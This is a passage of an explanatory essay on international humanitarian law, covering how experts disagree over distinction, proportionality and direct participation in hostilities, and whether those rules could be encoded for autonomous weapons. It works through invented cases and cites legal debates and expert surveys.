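# Expert disagreement about law and ethics, and the encoding of rules for combatants

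## The laws of war and what it means to encode them

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, governs how people may fight once a war has begun. Its rules limit whom and what soldiers may attack and how much harm an attack may cause to bystanders, and attackers must take steps beforehand to reduce that harm. Lawyers, officers and philosophers who know these rules well still disagree about what they require. Armies have always lived with this disagreement because a commander decides one case at a time and can ask a legal adviser. A machine that applies the rules needs its answers in advance. Some argue that nobody can write those answers down as a single set without taking sides in the disagreement, and that this is a reason not to write them.

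In an invented case, two states are at war, and the staff of an army brigade has moved into the ground floor of an apartment block to run the defence of the town. Nine civilians still live on the two floors above. A local electrician who belongs to no army is standing guard at the gate. He does this three nights a week, with a rifle the brigade lends him, and works as an electrician on his other days. The attackers can bomb the block tonight. Their planners expect the bomb to destroy the headquarters and kill about five of the nine residents. Sending infantry instead would probably spare the residents, but some of the soldiers would die. The staff may leave within two days.

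Lawyers often test the law on cases like these. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research announced a book of them, the *Field Manual Multi-Domain Scenario Catalogue* (2026). It contains air, land and sea scenarios, each with questions about compliance, so that states can see where their interpretations of international humanitarian law differ.

### Where the rules come from

Much of the treaty law on attacks is in Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the four Geneva Conventions of 1949. By June 2025, 175 states had ratified it, according to the encyclopedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed it but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey did not sign, so several states that fight often are not parties to it.

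A customary rule arises from what states generally do in the belief that the law obliges them, and it can bind a state that has joined no treaty on the matter. One reason the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) gave for compiling such rules was that a treaty may not address a problem or may not bind the state concerned. In *Proportionality in Attack (Rule 14)*, a chapter of the resulting study, Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2012) found that state practice establishes the rule against excessive civilian harm as custom in wars both between states and within them.

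A national manual records how one state interprets treaties and customary law for its own forces. The US Department of Defense first issued its Law of War Manual in June 2015, and Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* describes it as authoritative legal guidance for the department's personnel. In July 2023 the department added a presumption that people are civilians. Voss (2023), in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department’s Law of War*, counts this among significant changes to the department's interpretation of the law, but says the revisions left confusion about how to carry them out. Groups of experts also write international manuals, such as the San Remo Manual of 1994 on war at sea. Dahl (2026), in *International Military Manuals as Sources of Law or Guidance for Best Practice*, asks whether these manuals are sources of law or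 only guidance for good practice. Another international manual, the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Manual on International Law Applicable to Artificial Intelligence in Warfare*, is in preparation.

The rules closest to the soldier are the rules of engagement, a state's orders to its own forces about when they may use force. Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary’s Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) defines them as official directives on when, where, how and against whom force may be used, and insists that they must always comply with the laws of war. *Hegseth’s 'Stupid Rules of Engagement' Line and What ROE Actually Do* (2026), an article on Military.com, describes them as a "practical translation layer" between the law and split-second decisions that settles, for instance, what "hostile intent" means in context and what a soldier must try before escalating. They can be stricter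 than the law. The attackers' government could order its pilots not to attack any inhabited building, and that policy would protect the headquarters from the bomb even if the law allowed the attack. But since the orders must stay within the law, whoever drafts them must take a view on where the law's limits lie.

### The three rules on attack

Assume that both states in the headquarters case have ratified the Protocol, whose text the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library reproduces.

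Distinction is the rule that attackers may direct attacks only at combatants, at civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, and at military objectives. Article 48 states the general duty. Under Article 52(2), an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and its destruction or capture offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances ruling at the time. Schmitt (2026), in *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target*, applies the same two conditions to civilian infrastructure in general. The apartment block meets them through its use while the staff is inside, and may stop meeting them when the staff leaves. For people, Article 51(2) forbids attacks on civilians, and Article 51(3) gives them this protection "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". The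 electrician is a civilian under Article 50 because he belongs to no armed force, so whether he may be attacked depends on whether he is taking a direct part in hostilities at the time.

The proportionality rule applies once the target is lawful. Article 51(5)(b) prohibits an attack whose expected harm to civilians and their property would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Both the harm and the advantage are forecasts, so the attack would not become unlawful just because the bomb unexpectedly killed all nine residents. Its proportionality depends on what the planners could foresee. According to The Regulatory Review's *Autonomous Weapons Under International Humanitarian Law*, Charles Trumbull, a US State Department lawyer writing in a personal capacity, argues that because the legal test is whether a human decision was reasonable on the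 information available, commanders have a range of acceptable responses to the same situation.

Article 57 requires those who plan an attack to take precautions. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means and methods that minimize civilian harm, call off the attack if it turns out to be disproportionate, and give effective warning where circumstances permit. According to the ICRC, an attack on a military objective is lawful only if it respects both these precautions and the rule of proportionality. Planners could therefore show that five civilian deaths are not excessive and still break the law by not using a smaller bomb that would have destroyed the target with less harm to civilians.

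### What encoding requires

To encode a norm is to state it so that a machine can apply it to a case without further human interpretation. A rule set is the whole body of norms in that form, with their definitions, thresholds and priorities. The most obvious use for a rule set would be in an autonomous weapon system. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, starts from the fact that no one can agree on what that term means. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, define it as a weapon that, once switched on, finds and chooses its own targets and uses force against them with no further human input. It works from target profiles and technical indicators that people program beforehand, without necessarily knowing which target it will strike, where or when.

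In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a targeting doctrine that envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, although an official said that a human stays in the loop for critical decisions. That November, states meeting in Geneva gave themselves two years to draft an instrument on autonomous weapons but left its legal status open, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

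A rule set needs at least the following.

- Defined terms. The Protocol does not define "direct part in hostilities". A machine at the apartment block needs a definition that takes in the electrician or leaves him out.
- A test for each condition, in terms of something that sensors or databases can supply: a rifle, a position beside the gate, radio traffic from the ground floor.
- Thresholds, both for how sure the machine must be and for how much harm is too much.
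- An order of priority, for cases in which two norms point in different directions.
- A default for missing facts. Here the Protocol helps. Under Article 50(1) a person counts as a civilian in case of doubt, and under Article 52(3) attackers must presume that a dwelling or a school is not in military use. Yet a default needs a threshold of its own. If the software puts the probability that the staff is still in the building at 97 per cent, somebody must already have decided whether the other three per cent is doubt.

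A crude encoding of the rules for bombing a building shows how much is missing. Let *H* be the civilian harm expected from an attack, *A* the military advantage anticipated, and *t*(*A*) the greatest harm that the rule set tolerates for that advantage. The machine may attack only if

- the probability that the building is a military objective is at least *p*;
- *H* ≤ *t*(*A*); and
- no feasible alternative offers a similar advantage with a smaller *H*.

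Each line is recognisably based on Articles 52 and 57, but the numbers have no basis in either. The Protocol gives no value for *p*. To compute *H*, a programmer has to put deaths, injuries and damaged property on one scale, because Article 51(5)(b) covers any "combination thereof" and supplies no weights. *A* has no natural unit. *The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law* says that IHL contains no objective standard of what is excessive, which leaves *t* undefined. It adds that, according to the ICRC's commentaries, the purpose of the rule is to have armed forces work out the limit for themselves. Applying the word "feasible" in the last line also requires a decision about whether an infantry raid in which some of the attackers would die counts as an alternative.

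Software can assist targeting without encoding the law in this sense. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, describes a more cautious design in the Lieber Institute's *Coding the Law of Armed Conflict* (2022). Lawyers and programmers identify the relevant rules and the facts that bear on them, then train an algorithm on past cases to predict, with a stated level of confidence, what a person or object is. A military lawyer then interprets the law and applies it to the prediction. Deeks thinks it is very difficult to translate abstract legal concepts directly into code. She also expects the work to force officials to agree more closely on which law applies and which facts matter, possibly before the system is used in the field. Designers thus make some legal choices that commanders would otherwise make, even when a lawyer makes the final decision.

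Boulanin and colleagues found states and experts split into two camps over whether anyone could go further and encode the judgements themselves. Some see this as a technical question whose answer depends on the target and the surroundings, since a warship on the open sea is easier to model than a man at a gate. Others hold that distinction, proportionality and precautions demand value judgements in context, which no algorithm can make in a human's place. Philosophers would describe much of this as a dispute about codifiability, which a practice of judgement has if all its correct verdicts follow from rules that someone can state. The argument from disagreement does not depend on which camp is right, because even if every lawyer could turn their own judgement into flawless code, two lawyers might write different programs.

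### Competent experts and the ways they disagree

Two military lawyers might study the headquarters case and reach opposite verdicts. Whether either is incompetent should depend on how they worked. A competent expert is a person with the training, information and care that the question requires, whatever answer he or she gives. For the bombing of the block, that means someone who knows the treaty and the custom, understands enough about weapons to follow the planners' estimates, has read the file, and has weighed the considerations against his or her own view. An outsider could check all of this without seeing the verdict. If the definition included getting the answer right, competent experts could never disagree, and nobody could identify one without already knowing the answer.

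Many disagreements between such people are about facts. If one lawyer believes that nine people live upstairs and the other believes that twenty do, they could settle the matter by checking the building. Disagreements about forecasts are also factual, because events could in principle settle them. For example, two analysts with the same data may disagree about how many residents the bomb will kill. Four other kinds of disagreement would remain even if both lawyers knew everything about the building, the bomb and the electrician.

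*Content disagreement* is about what a legal norm requires, so the two sides are in effect working with different rules. Suppose the electrician hands back his rifle at dawn and goes to mend wiring. One lawyer reads "for such time as" in Article 51(3) to mean that he regains his protection that morning. Her colleague reads the phrase to mean that a man with a standing arrangement loses his protection for as long as the arrangement lasts, including on his free days.

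In an *application disagreement*, the experts accept the same norm but reach different verdicts on the case. Both lawyers would write out the proportionality rule identically, and they agree on the estimate of five deaths and on the headquarters' value to the town's defence. One finds the deaths excessive and the other does not. The border with content disagreement is not always sharp, since one could say that the two attach different meanings to "excessive". A workable check is to ask each of them to state the norm in full. If the statements match but the verdicts differ, the disagreement is about application.

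*Ranking disagreement* concerns which of two accepted norms prevails when they conflict. A commander has a duty to spare the residents and a duty not to sacrifice his own soldiers needlessly. The bomb is safer for the soldiers than the raid but more dangerous for the residents. Two officers may fully accept both duties and still choose differently.

Finally, experts may have an *intent disagreement*, which is about what the people who made a norm meant by it, or whether their meaning counts. One lawyer may think the delegates who adopted Article 51(3) in 1977 meant a part-time guard to regain his protection every morning. Another may think they had no such person in mind, and a third may reply that only the text binds states, whatever the delegates intended. Such a dispute often underlies a content disagreement, but lawyers who disagree about the delegates' intentions may still agree on how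 to read the article today.

### The argument from disagreement

With these terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. A single rule set must fix, before the fighting, one answer for each case it covers.
2. On many such cases competent experts give conflicting answers.
3. The conflict would not vanish with more information or care.
4. No procedure for choosing among the answers is itself undisputed.
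5. So the rule set settles disputed questions by its authors' choice.
6. That is a reason against fixing it.

The opening premise rests on what a rule set is. A machine facing the electrician cannot leave his status undecided, since holding fire is also an answer. Its designers may have it pass some cases to a human, but then the rule set does not cover those cases. The claim about conflicting answers in (2) is empirical and limited to "many" cases. The argument is consistent with much of the law being plain. No competent lawyer thinks, for example, that the attackers may bomb an inhabited block of no military use. Premise (3) excludes both factual disagreements and verdicts that one of the experts would withdraw after a second look.

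According to premise (4), experts who disagree about the electrician will also disagree about who has the standing to decide his case, so the choice of procedure is disputed too. The premise is meant to address the objection that someone could simply decide, whether the attackers' defence ministry, a court or a panel by vote. Any of these procedures could produce an answer, but experts would disagree about which one to use. This is meant to lead to (5). A "choice" need not be a whim. The authors may have excellent reasons for their reading of Article 51(3), but other competent people have considered those reasons and found them insufficient.

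The last step moves from a description to the conclusion that there is a reason against fixing the rule set. That conclusion is modest, because other reasons might outweigh this one. The step also needs a premise missing from the list, which is that it is wrong, or at least a serious drawback, for a few authors to settle disputed questions for the people who must live with the results. In the headquarters case, those people are the attackers' infantry, the nine residents, the brigade staff and the electrician.

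## Disagreement about what the law says

Premise (2) of the argument from disagreement is that competent experts give conflicting answers on many cases. Some of the best-documented evidence for this comes from content disagreement. Experts may disagree about what a norm requires because a word in it has no settled meaning for the case at hand, or because they do not accept the same texts and practices as law. Even lawyers who accept the same texts and practices may disagree about what makes a statement of law true.

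### Vehicles in the park

The Oxford philosopher H.L.A. Hart gave the standard example of an unsettled word in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958). A rule forbids anyone to take a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart distinguished a core of settled meaning from a penumbra of debatable cases, and in *The Concept of Law* (1961) he called this feature of rules their open texture. Lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts, he argued, so they have not decided what they want in the cases they did not foresee. The council that banned vehicles was thinking of traffic and never weighed quiet in the park against a child's pleasure in an electric toy car, so an official who meets the child has to make that choice. Hart thought rules could settle every case in advance only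 if the world had a finite number of features and lawmakers knew them all.

Lon Fuller of Harvard replied the same year in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*. He imagined local patriots who want to mount a working military truck from the Second World War on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is plainly a vehicle, but it is far from clear that the rule forbids the memorial. Fuller also imagined a rule against sleeping in railway stations. A passenger nods off upright while waiting for a late train, and a tramp has settled on a bench with a blanket and pillow but is still awake. Only the passenger is asleep, but the rule is hardly meant for him. Fuller concluded that people find easy cases easy because they already know the rule's purpose. Frederick Schauer later defended Hart, arguing that the truck is a vehicle, that the rule does forbid it, and that Fuller has merely found a good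 reason for an exception.

If Hart is right, designers of a rule set could encode the core of clear cases and have the machine pass the borderline cases, the penumbra, to a human. But if Fuller is right, the machine cannot use its confidence to tell which cases to pass on, because image-recognition software would label the memorial truck a vehicle with near certainty, even though it is unclear whether the rule applies to it.

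Lawyers may also disagree about which sources make law. The Statute of the International Court of Justice lists treaties, custom and general principles, and adds court decisions and scholars' writings as subsidiary means of finding the rules. Adams suggests in *W. Hays Parks and the Law of War* that scholars have more persuasive power over practitioners in IHL than in perhaps any other area of law, partly because international law is so ambiguous. Michael Schmitt, one of those scholars, insists that only states make international law, through treaties or practice. Two lawyers who read the same sources but give different weight to an ICRC commentary can therefore disagree about what the rules are.

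In *Law's Empire* (1986), Ronald Dworkin described a deeper kind of dispute, which he called theoretical disagreement, about the grounds that make a proposition of law true. In his example, a New York case of 1889, Elmer Palmer had poisoned his grandfather, whose will left him most of the estate. The state's law on wills had no exception for murderers. The judges agreed about the facts and the wording of the statute. Most of them held that Palmer could not inherit, because the statute had to be read together with the principle that nobody may profit from his own wrong. A dissenting judge thought the text settled the matter in Palmer's favour. Dworkin argued that if law were only whatever officials agree to treat as law, as Hart held, such judges would have nothing to argue about.

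Brian Leiter answered in *Explaining Theoretical Disagreement* (2009) that the judges in such cases are either mistaken or arguing for a change in the law. They may honestly believe that the law settles the point when officials share no practice that would settle it. Or they may know that the law does not settle it, and present their view of what the law should be as a finding about what it is. Leiter added that such disputes are rare compared with the mass of legal questions on which everyone agrees.

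If many disputes about IHL are advocacy, premise (2) loses some of its support, since a lawyer arguing a brief may not believe the other side is wrong. But this does little to help the designers of a rule set, because Leiter's account implies that they have no law to encode where officials share no practice.

### Who takes a direct part in hostilities

Article 51(3) of Additional Protocol I and the matching protocol on civil wars use the same wording, and neither defines direct participation in hostilities. For years the authorities preferred to leave it undefined. Schmitt recounts that the British manual treats direct participation as a question of fact, and that the US Navy's handbook tells combatants to judge case by case. The international criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in *Tadić* that it was unnecessary to define the line exactly. Schmitt complains that there was no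 agreed basis for making these case-by-case judgements.

The ICRC tried to supply one. With the TMC Asser Institute, a research centre in The Hague, it held five meetings between 2003 and 2008, each with 40 to 50 legal experts from armed forces, governments, universities and non-governmental organisations. Melzer (2009), in *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities*, set out ten recommendations on the ICRC's behalf. Under the Guidance, a civilian's act counts as direct participation only if it meets three criteria together:

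- *Threshold of harm.* The act is likely to harm a party's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy people or objects that the law protects from attack.
- *Direct causation.* The act causes that harm directly, or forms an integral part of a coordinated operation that does.
- *Belligerent nexus.* The purpose of the act is to cause the harm in support of one party and to the detriment of another.

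The Guidance treats full-time fighters for armed groups differently. It no longer counts a person as a civilian if he has a "continuous combat function", a lasting role in the group that involves direct participation in hostilities. The enemy may attack him at any time while he holds that role, even when he is asleep. People who recruit, finance or make propaganda for the group, or who make its weapons outside any specific operation, remain civilians.

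The organisers had planned a consensus document. Schmitt, who took part throughout and presented one of the founding papers, reports that a significant number of experts, including himself, found parts of the draft so objectionable that they asked the ICRC to delete their names, in case readers took their inclusion as support. The ICRC then published the text without naming any participants. This is a dissenter's account, but the Guidance is consistent with it. Melzer states in the introduction that the text does not necessarily reflect a unanimous or even a majority opinion of the experts.

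Four critics published their objections in a single issue of New York University's journal of international law in 2010. Kenneth Watkin, a former head of the Canadian forces' legal branch, thought continuous combat function too narrow a test of membership. Under that test, an armed group's cooks and drivers keep the protection of civilians, while an army's cooks and drivers are lawful targets because they are soldiers. Schmitt makes the same point about cooks in his own article. In the Guidance, Melzer compares a group's support staff to the private contractors who accompany a regular army, who are also civilians, and a cook whose job included fighting would lose protection. Schmitt thinks the right comparison is with the uniformed cook. Whether the group's cook is a lawful target depends on which comparison is used, and the treaty does not specify one.

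Schmitt's main objection was about causation. Melzer takes directness to mean that the harm comes about "in one causal step", but according to Schmitt, nobody at the meetings ever suggested a single step. He imagines a civilian who reports troop movements to an intelligence centre, which analyses the report and passes the result to planners, who may wait before they attack. Several steps separate the report from the attack, yet Schmitt thinks the civilian is surely taking a direct part. He allows that the phrase may just be poor drafting, since the Guidance itself counts acts integral to an operation as direct participation.

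The two also differ over civilians who volunteer as human shields. Under the Guidance, people who physically block a bridge against advancing vehicles may be taking a direct part in hostilities. People who sit on a target to deter an air strike often are not, because they do not stop the bomb from reaching it. Schmitt replies that an attacker who has to call off a strike loses the same advantage whether the obstacle is physical or legal. Just Security calls his exchange with Melzer on this point an important debate. The disagreement affects the crude encoding of the headquarters case, where *H* is expected civilian harm, because attackers need not count direct participants in *H*. If three of the five residents whom the bomb would probably kill had stayed to protect the brigade staff, the attacker would count five expected deaths under the Guidance and two under Schmitt's view.

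William Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force lawyer, objected to the ICRC's treatment of time, above all to the rule that civilians who repeatedly join in attacks regain protection after each one. W. Hays Parks, a former Pentagon lawyer, attacked the recommendation on how much force soldiers may use against a lawful target, which some read as a duty to capture rather than kill where possible. He argued that the ICRC had no mandate from the experts to address the matter and had misstated the law. Parks's work significantly shaped legal doctrine on direct participation in hostilities, according to the Lieber Institute's *Hays Parks and Direct Participation in Hostilities*.

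Melzer replied to all four critics in the same journal, in *Keeping the Balance between Military Necessity and Humanity*. The title is a response to Schmitt's recurring criticism that the Guidance repeatedly gives military necessity too little weight.

Their disagreement over civilians who repeatedly take part in hostilities shows how hard it is to settle such a charge. Under the rule lawyers call the revolving door, a farmer who fights by night regains his protection every morning. The Guidance calls this an "integral part, not a malfunction" of IHL, because it prevents attacks on civilians who pose no military threat at the time. Schmitt answers that civilians lose protection because they have chosen to join the conflict, whatever threat they pose. Both men read the rule in light of its purpose, as Fuller recommended, but they disagree about what that purpose is. The expert group was also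 divided. The report on its last meeting, ICRC (2008), lists arguments for and against a continuous loss of protection for persistent participants under separate headings.

### A part-time bomb-maker

An invented case shows where these positions lead to different verdicts. In a civil war, a man who belongs to no armed group repairs radios in a town near the fighting. On Tuesday evening he builds a roadside bomb in his workshop, with no particular attack in mind. On Friday night he drives out and buries it under a road that government convoys use. On Saturday he is back in the shop, and he plans to build and plant another bomb the following week.

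The table adds a reading that, according to Schmitt, was popular among the experts. On this reading, participation includes the time before and after a hostile act for as long as there is a causal connection to it.

| | Guidance (Melzer) | Causal-connection reading | Schmitt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, building the bomb | Protected | Open to attack | Open to attack if he will probably use the bomb soon and nearby |
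| Friday, burying it | Open to attack | Open to attack | Open to attack |
| Saturday, repairing radios | Protected | Protected, once no causal connection remains | Open to attack until he clearly gives up fighting |

Everyone agrees about Friday. The Guidance treats Tuesday's work at the bench as building up a capacity to cause harm, which is indirect participation. It would count as direct participation if the man were building the bomb as an integral part of a specific planned operation. Schmitt thinks it is a mistake to compare this work with that of a distant munitions factory. He compares the man to a lookout, who may not know which attack his report will serve but whose information somebody will use within hours. Melzer himself records that the experts remained divided over whether building such devices could amount to preparing a concrete operation, and cites the discussion in ICRC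 (2006), the report on that year's meeting.

Suppose instead that he never plants a bomb and a courier collects each one. Under the Guidance he is a civilian who makes weapons, and he keeps his protection from attack all week unless he builds for a specific operation. If he joins the courier's group but still only makes bombs, the Guidance still counts him as a civilian. On Schmitt's view he has joined a fighting force, and government troops may attack him even when he is in bed. Watkin's position leads to the same result, since he would count members who supply and support the fighters as part of the force.

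The US Department of Defense's Law of War Manual lists considerations to weigh instead of criteria that an act must satisfy. It counts assembling bombs as direct participation when this happens close to their use in space or time, and it rejects the revolving door for people with a pattern of taking part. Krebsbach (2017), in *Totality of the Circumstances*, contrasts this approach with the Guidance. He describes the ICRC as a private international organisation and the United States as a nation that had then been fighting continuously for more than fifteen years. The description supports Leiter's suspicion of advocacy, since each institution reads the law in a way that suits its work. But it does not show that either reading is insincere, or help a programmer choose between them.

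Even if everyone adopted one of these tests, it could not be encoded as it stands. The causal-connection reading works backwards from an attack, so applying it on Tuesday would require predicting whether an attack will follow on Friday. Schmitt would let a fighter regain protection through "extended non-participation", but a programmer would have to specify how many weeks that is. Under the Guidance, the answer depends on whether the man has a specific operation in mind, which a camera outside the workshop cannot record.

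### Which rules are custom

Lawyers who disagree about the sources of law may not reach the question of what a phrase means. In a case on targeted killings that Israel's Supreme Court decided in 2006, the government argued that the words "for such time" in Article 51(3) bound only states that had joined the Protocol, which Israel has not. The court rejected the argument. Schmitt reports that it accepted the phrase as customary law and took the issue to be how to interpret it.

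The largest attempt to set out the rules of customary humanitarian law is the ICRC study by Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, first published in 2005, which lists 161 rules and supports them with volumes of national practice. In November 2006 John Bellinger, the US State Department's legal adviser, and William Haynes, the Pentagon's general counsel, sent the ICRC a long criticism of the study's method. They objected that it relied too heavily on written material, such as military manuals, and too little on what armies do in operations. They also thought it gave too much weight to statements by the ICRC and non-governmental organisations, and too little to the practice of the states that fight most. Finally, they complained that Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck had inferred a sense of legal obligation from documents that might express only policy or a treaty commitment.

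Bellinger and Haynes tested four of the rules in detail. One forbids methods of warfare that are intended or likely to cause widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment. The study had noted that the United States appeared to be a persistent objector to this rule, meaning a state that is not bound by a customary rule because it has consistently opposed it from the start. The American lawyers denied that the rule was customary law.

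Henckaerts replied in 2007 that the study had examined both what states do and what they say. He argued that official manuals and statements are themselves state practice, and said the study had not treated the views of private organisations as such. In his view, practice that is dense enough usually also shows a sense of obligation, which then needs no separate proof. On the states that fight most, he replied that any state may find itself at war and that all have an interest in the rules.

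Henckaerts has a practical point in his favour, since outsiders rarely know whether an army did not bomb a bridge because of the law or because it was short of aircraft. The Yugoslav tribunal gave a similar reason in 1995 for relying on official statements and manuals. But Bellinger and Haynes are right that a state may write a generous rule into its manual as policy without accepting that every other state has the same duty. The two sides have what Dworkin called a theoretical disagreement about what makes a rule customary, and no amount of further practice would settle it by itself.

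A narrower dispute concerns Article 57(3), which requires an attacker who can choose between several targets of similar military value to pick the one likely to endanger civilians least. The ICRC study lists this rule as customary law. In a January 1991 telegram quoted by Just Security, the US State Department said that the provision was not customary law and was "not mandatory", though an attacker could follow it if the mission and the acceptable risk allowed. Lawyers have since argued about how much weight the telegram carries. The same Just Security article disputes one scholar's description of it as a mere Army statement, traces that description to a possibly misleading footnote in the ICRC study, and notes that the State Department published the extract in its own digest of American legal practice. Designers of software that ranks targets would have to decide whether to treat Article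 57(3) as a constraint or as an option that the mission can override, and their choice would depend partly on how they read the telegram.

A state can also change its position, as the United States did on the presumption of civilian status. According to Schmitt, lawyers generally think the Protocol's version, in Article 50(1), reflects customary law. But in its 2015 Law of War Manual, the US Department of Defense denied that customary law contained any such presumption, for people or for objects. The department reversed this position in its July 2023 revision, which requires commanders to presume that people and objects are protected from attack unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives.

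The revision brought the American position much closer to the Protocol's, but it did not say how strong the information has to be. Schmitt reports that most of the experts who met at the ICRC thought an attacker must hold fire if the doubt would make a reasonable combatant hesitate. He limits the effect of this standard for repeat participants. If the radio repairer has given up bomb-making and the attackers have no reason to know it, attacking him is a reasonable mistake, and Schmitt thinks the repairer should bear the risk of it. Under the Guidance, the repairer regained his protection when he returned from the road, so even attackers who knew everything about his past would need evidence of a new hostile act.

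### Whether the law requires a human to judge

Experts also disagree about whether IHL allows a machine to make these assessments at all. In its October 2025 position paper on autonomous weapons, the ICRC argues that human commanders and combatants must determine whether their attacks are lawful. It points to Article 57(2), which addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack". In its view, machines may carry out technical tasks, but a human has to judge whether the result is good enough for the attack to comply with the law.

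The ICRC says users must make their assessment before they switch an autonomous weapon on, and does not ask for a further human decision at the moment of each strike. The assessment must therefore cover every strike the weapon might carry out while active, so the ICRC would confine these weapons to targets whose legal status is likely to stay the same during that time. It regards their use against people as difficult if not impossible to reconcile with the law, because so much depends on conduct and intent. A civilian who steals weapons from a base may want to sell them or to arm the enemy, and only the second motive can make the theft direct participation in hostilities.

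Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, denies that the law requires human judgement in selecting and attacking targets. He reads Article 57 as requiring someone or something to complete an analysis. He thinks a machine would satisfy the article if it could one day complete that analysis at least as well as a person. He quotes Masahiro Kurosaki, who sees the law's focus on human decisions as a product of its history and open to revision.

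The disagreement is partly about the wording of Article 57. In 1977 humans planned attacks, and it is unclear from the text whether that was a requirement or merely a fact about the time. The disagreement is also about sources of law. Jensen observes that states hold widely different views and concludes that no prohibition exists at present. This assumes that whatever states have not agreed to forbid remains lawful. The ICRC derives its requirement from the structure of existing duties, so it needs no new agreement. It nevertheless cites one from 2019, in which a group of government experts on autonomous weapons affirmed that human judgement is "essential in order to ensure" that the use of these weapons complies with international law. A lawyer on the ICRC's side can read this as a legal condition, while Jensen could read it as a view about what current machines can do.

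A more recent article, *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), rejects a different claim, that autonomous weapons are unlawful because they cannot tell lawful targets from unlawful ones. It argues that distinction governs how people use weapons and cannot support a blanket ban on a type of weapon. It considers recognising a tank fairly simple, and even surrender less of an obstacle than critics suppose, because the law protects soldiers who clearly express an intention to surrender, so nobody has to infer it. This view conflicts with the ICRC's doubts about attacks on people. It still leaves much to human judgement, since commanders must decide where a weapon with known weaknesses may operate.

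*Compliance with International Humanitarian Law in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bruun, Bo and Goussac, 2023) reports on a workshop in Stockholm with 27 legal experts from states, international organisations and universities. All of them agreed that such weapons may add to human decisions to use force but may not replace them. They also accepted that people may rely on autonomous functions to inform and carry out parts of their legal assessments, but disagreed about how far that reliance may go. One workshop cannot represent all states, but its results suggest that the strong form of Jensen's position is a minority view, and that most of the dispute is about how much reliance the law allows.

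Even people who agree that humans must make the legal judgments may disagree about what counts as one attack. The Protocol defines an attack as an act of violence against the adversary. If a weapon circles over a valley and can strike six vehicles in an afternoon, its users may have launched one attack or six. The ICRC acknowledges divergent views and submits that each selection of a target is a separate attack, which begins when a human activates the weapon. A programmer who accepts this has to run the proportionality test separately for each vehicle. If all six strikes were a single attack, the military value of one vehicle could outweigh civilian deaths near another.

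### What nobody disputes

Records of expert meetings make the law look more uncertain than it is, because organisers convene experts to discuss the questions that divide them. Leiter makes a similar point about the cases that reach appeal courts. Even the meetings on direct participation produced considerable agreement. Despite his objections, Schmitt reports that most of the experts thought the three criteria reflected the group's broad understanding. Melzer records general agreement that workers in an ammunition factory do not take a direct part in hostilities, and a prevailing view that civilians who guard captured soldiers do. According to Schmitt, the experts also accepted that a lookout who reports enemy movements takes a direct part, as does every member of a team that flies an armed drone. They all agreed that civilians whom a fighter forces to shield a target do not take a direct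 part.

The other disputes also leave basic rules unchallenged. Bellinger and Haynes examined four of the 161 rules. That does not mean they accepted the other 157, but neither they nor Henckaerts doubted that distinction binds every state. Bruun and colleagues found that, after ten years of talks between governments, it was undisputed that the development and use of autonomous weapons must comply with IHL. Most of the hard questions do not arise for the weapons already in service. According to the ICRC, armed forces generally use them only against objects that are military objectives by their nature, such as incoming missiles, radars and warships, and mostly where no civilians are present.

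## Disagreement about how much civilian harm is excessive

Lawyers who agree on how to read every rule may still disagree about how to apply the rules to a particular attack. The proportionality rule is a good place to look for this kind of disagreement, because most lawyers accept it in much the same words and it sets no figure for how much civilian harm is excessive. A few researchers have given identical cases to large numbers of experts and compared their judgments.

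### Two targets and a blank to fill in

Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel first reported the main experiment in Hebrew for the Israel Democracy Institute, a research centre in Jerusalem, in *Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime is Proportionate* (2019). They then published it in English with Michael Skerker and Stephen de Wijze as *Unreliable protection* (2020). They recruited 289 academics from 11 countries who had published on the law or ethics of war, 234 officers from the American and Israeli armed forces, and 960 members of the American public. About half of the academics were American, and 70 per cent of them considered themselves qualified to serve on an official inquiry. The officers had served for 17 years on average, and most had combat experience.

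All respondents read about the same imaginary war. State B has invaded State A without justification to annex a large area, and after two weeks of fighting A has slowed the invaders but not driven them out. In one scenario, A can now bomb the headquarters of B's general staff, which would considerably damage B's ability to run the war. In the other, the target is a fairly small air base, one of three that B uses, and its loss would reduce B's air strikes in the region. Both targets are next to densely populated areas, and the opportunity to strike will probably be gone tomorrow. The researchers told respondents that A had no less harmful way to gain the same advantage, because people often confuse proportionality with the separate question of whether an attack is necessary.

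Respondents first said whether the target was a legitimate one, leaving civilian harm aside. Those who accepted it then chose between four answers:

- A may attack only if it endangers no civilian lives.
- A may attack at almost any cost in civilian lives.
- A may attack only if the number of civilians killed does not exceed a figure that the respondent fills in.
- The respondent cannot give a reasoned answer.

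The researchers also varied three things that should make no difference. Some respondents read about the headquarters first and others about the air base. Some were told that the army expected about 30 civilian deaths. This figure has no bearing on how many deaths would be too many, but it might still influence the answer, an effect psychologists call anchoring. And some were told that the attack had already happened and had killed 30 people. Hindsight is a particular danger in this field. Broude and Levy (2019), who designed a similar experiment around hindsight, point out in *Outcome Bias and Expertise* that investigators are allowed to consider only the information available when the commander decided.

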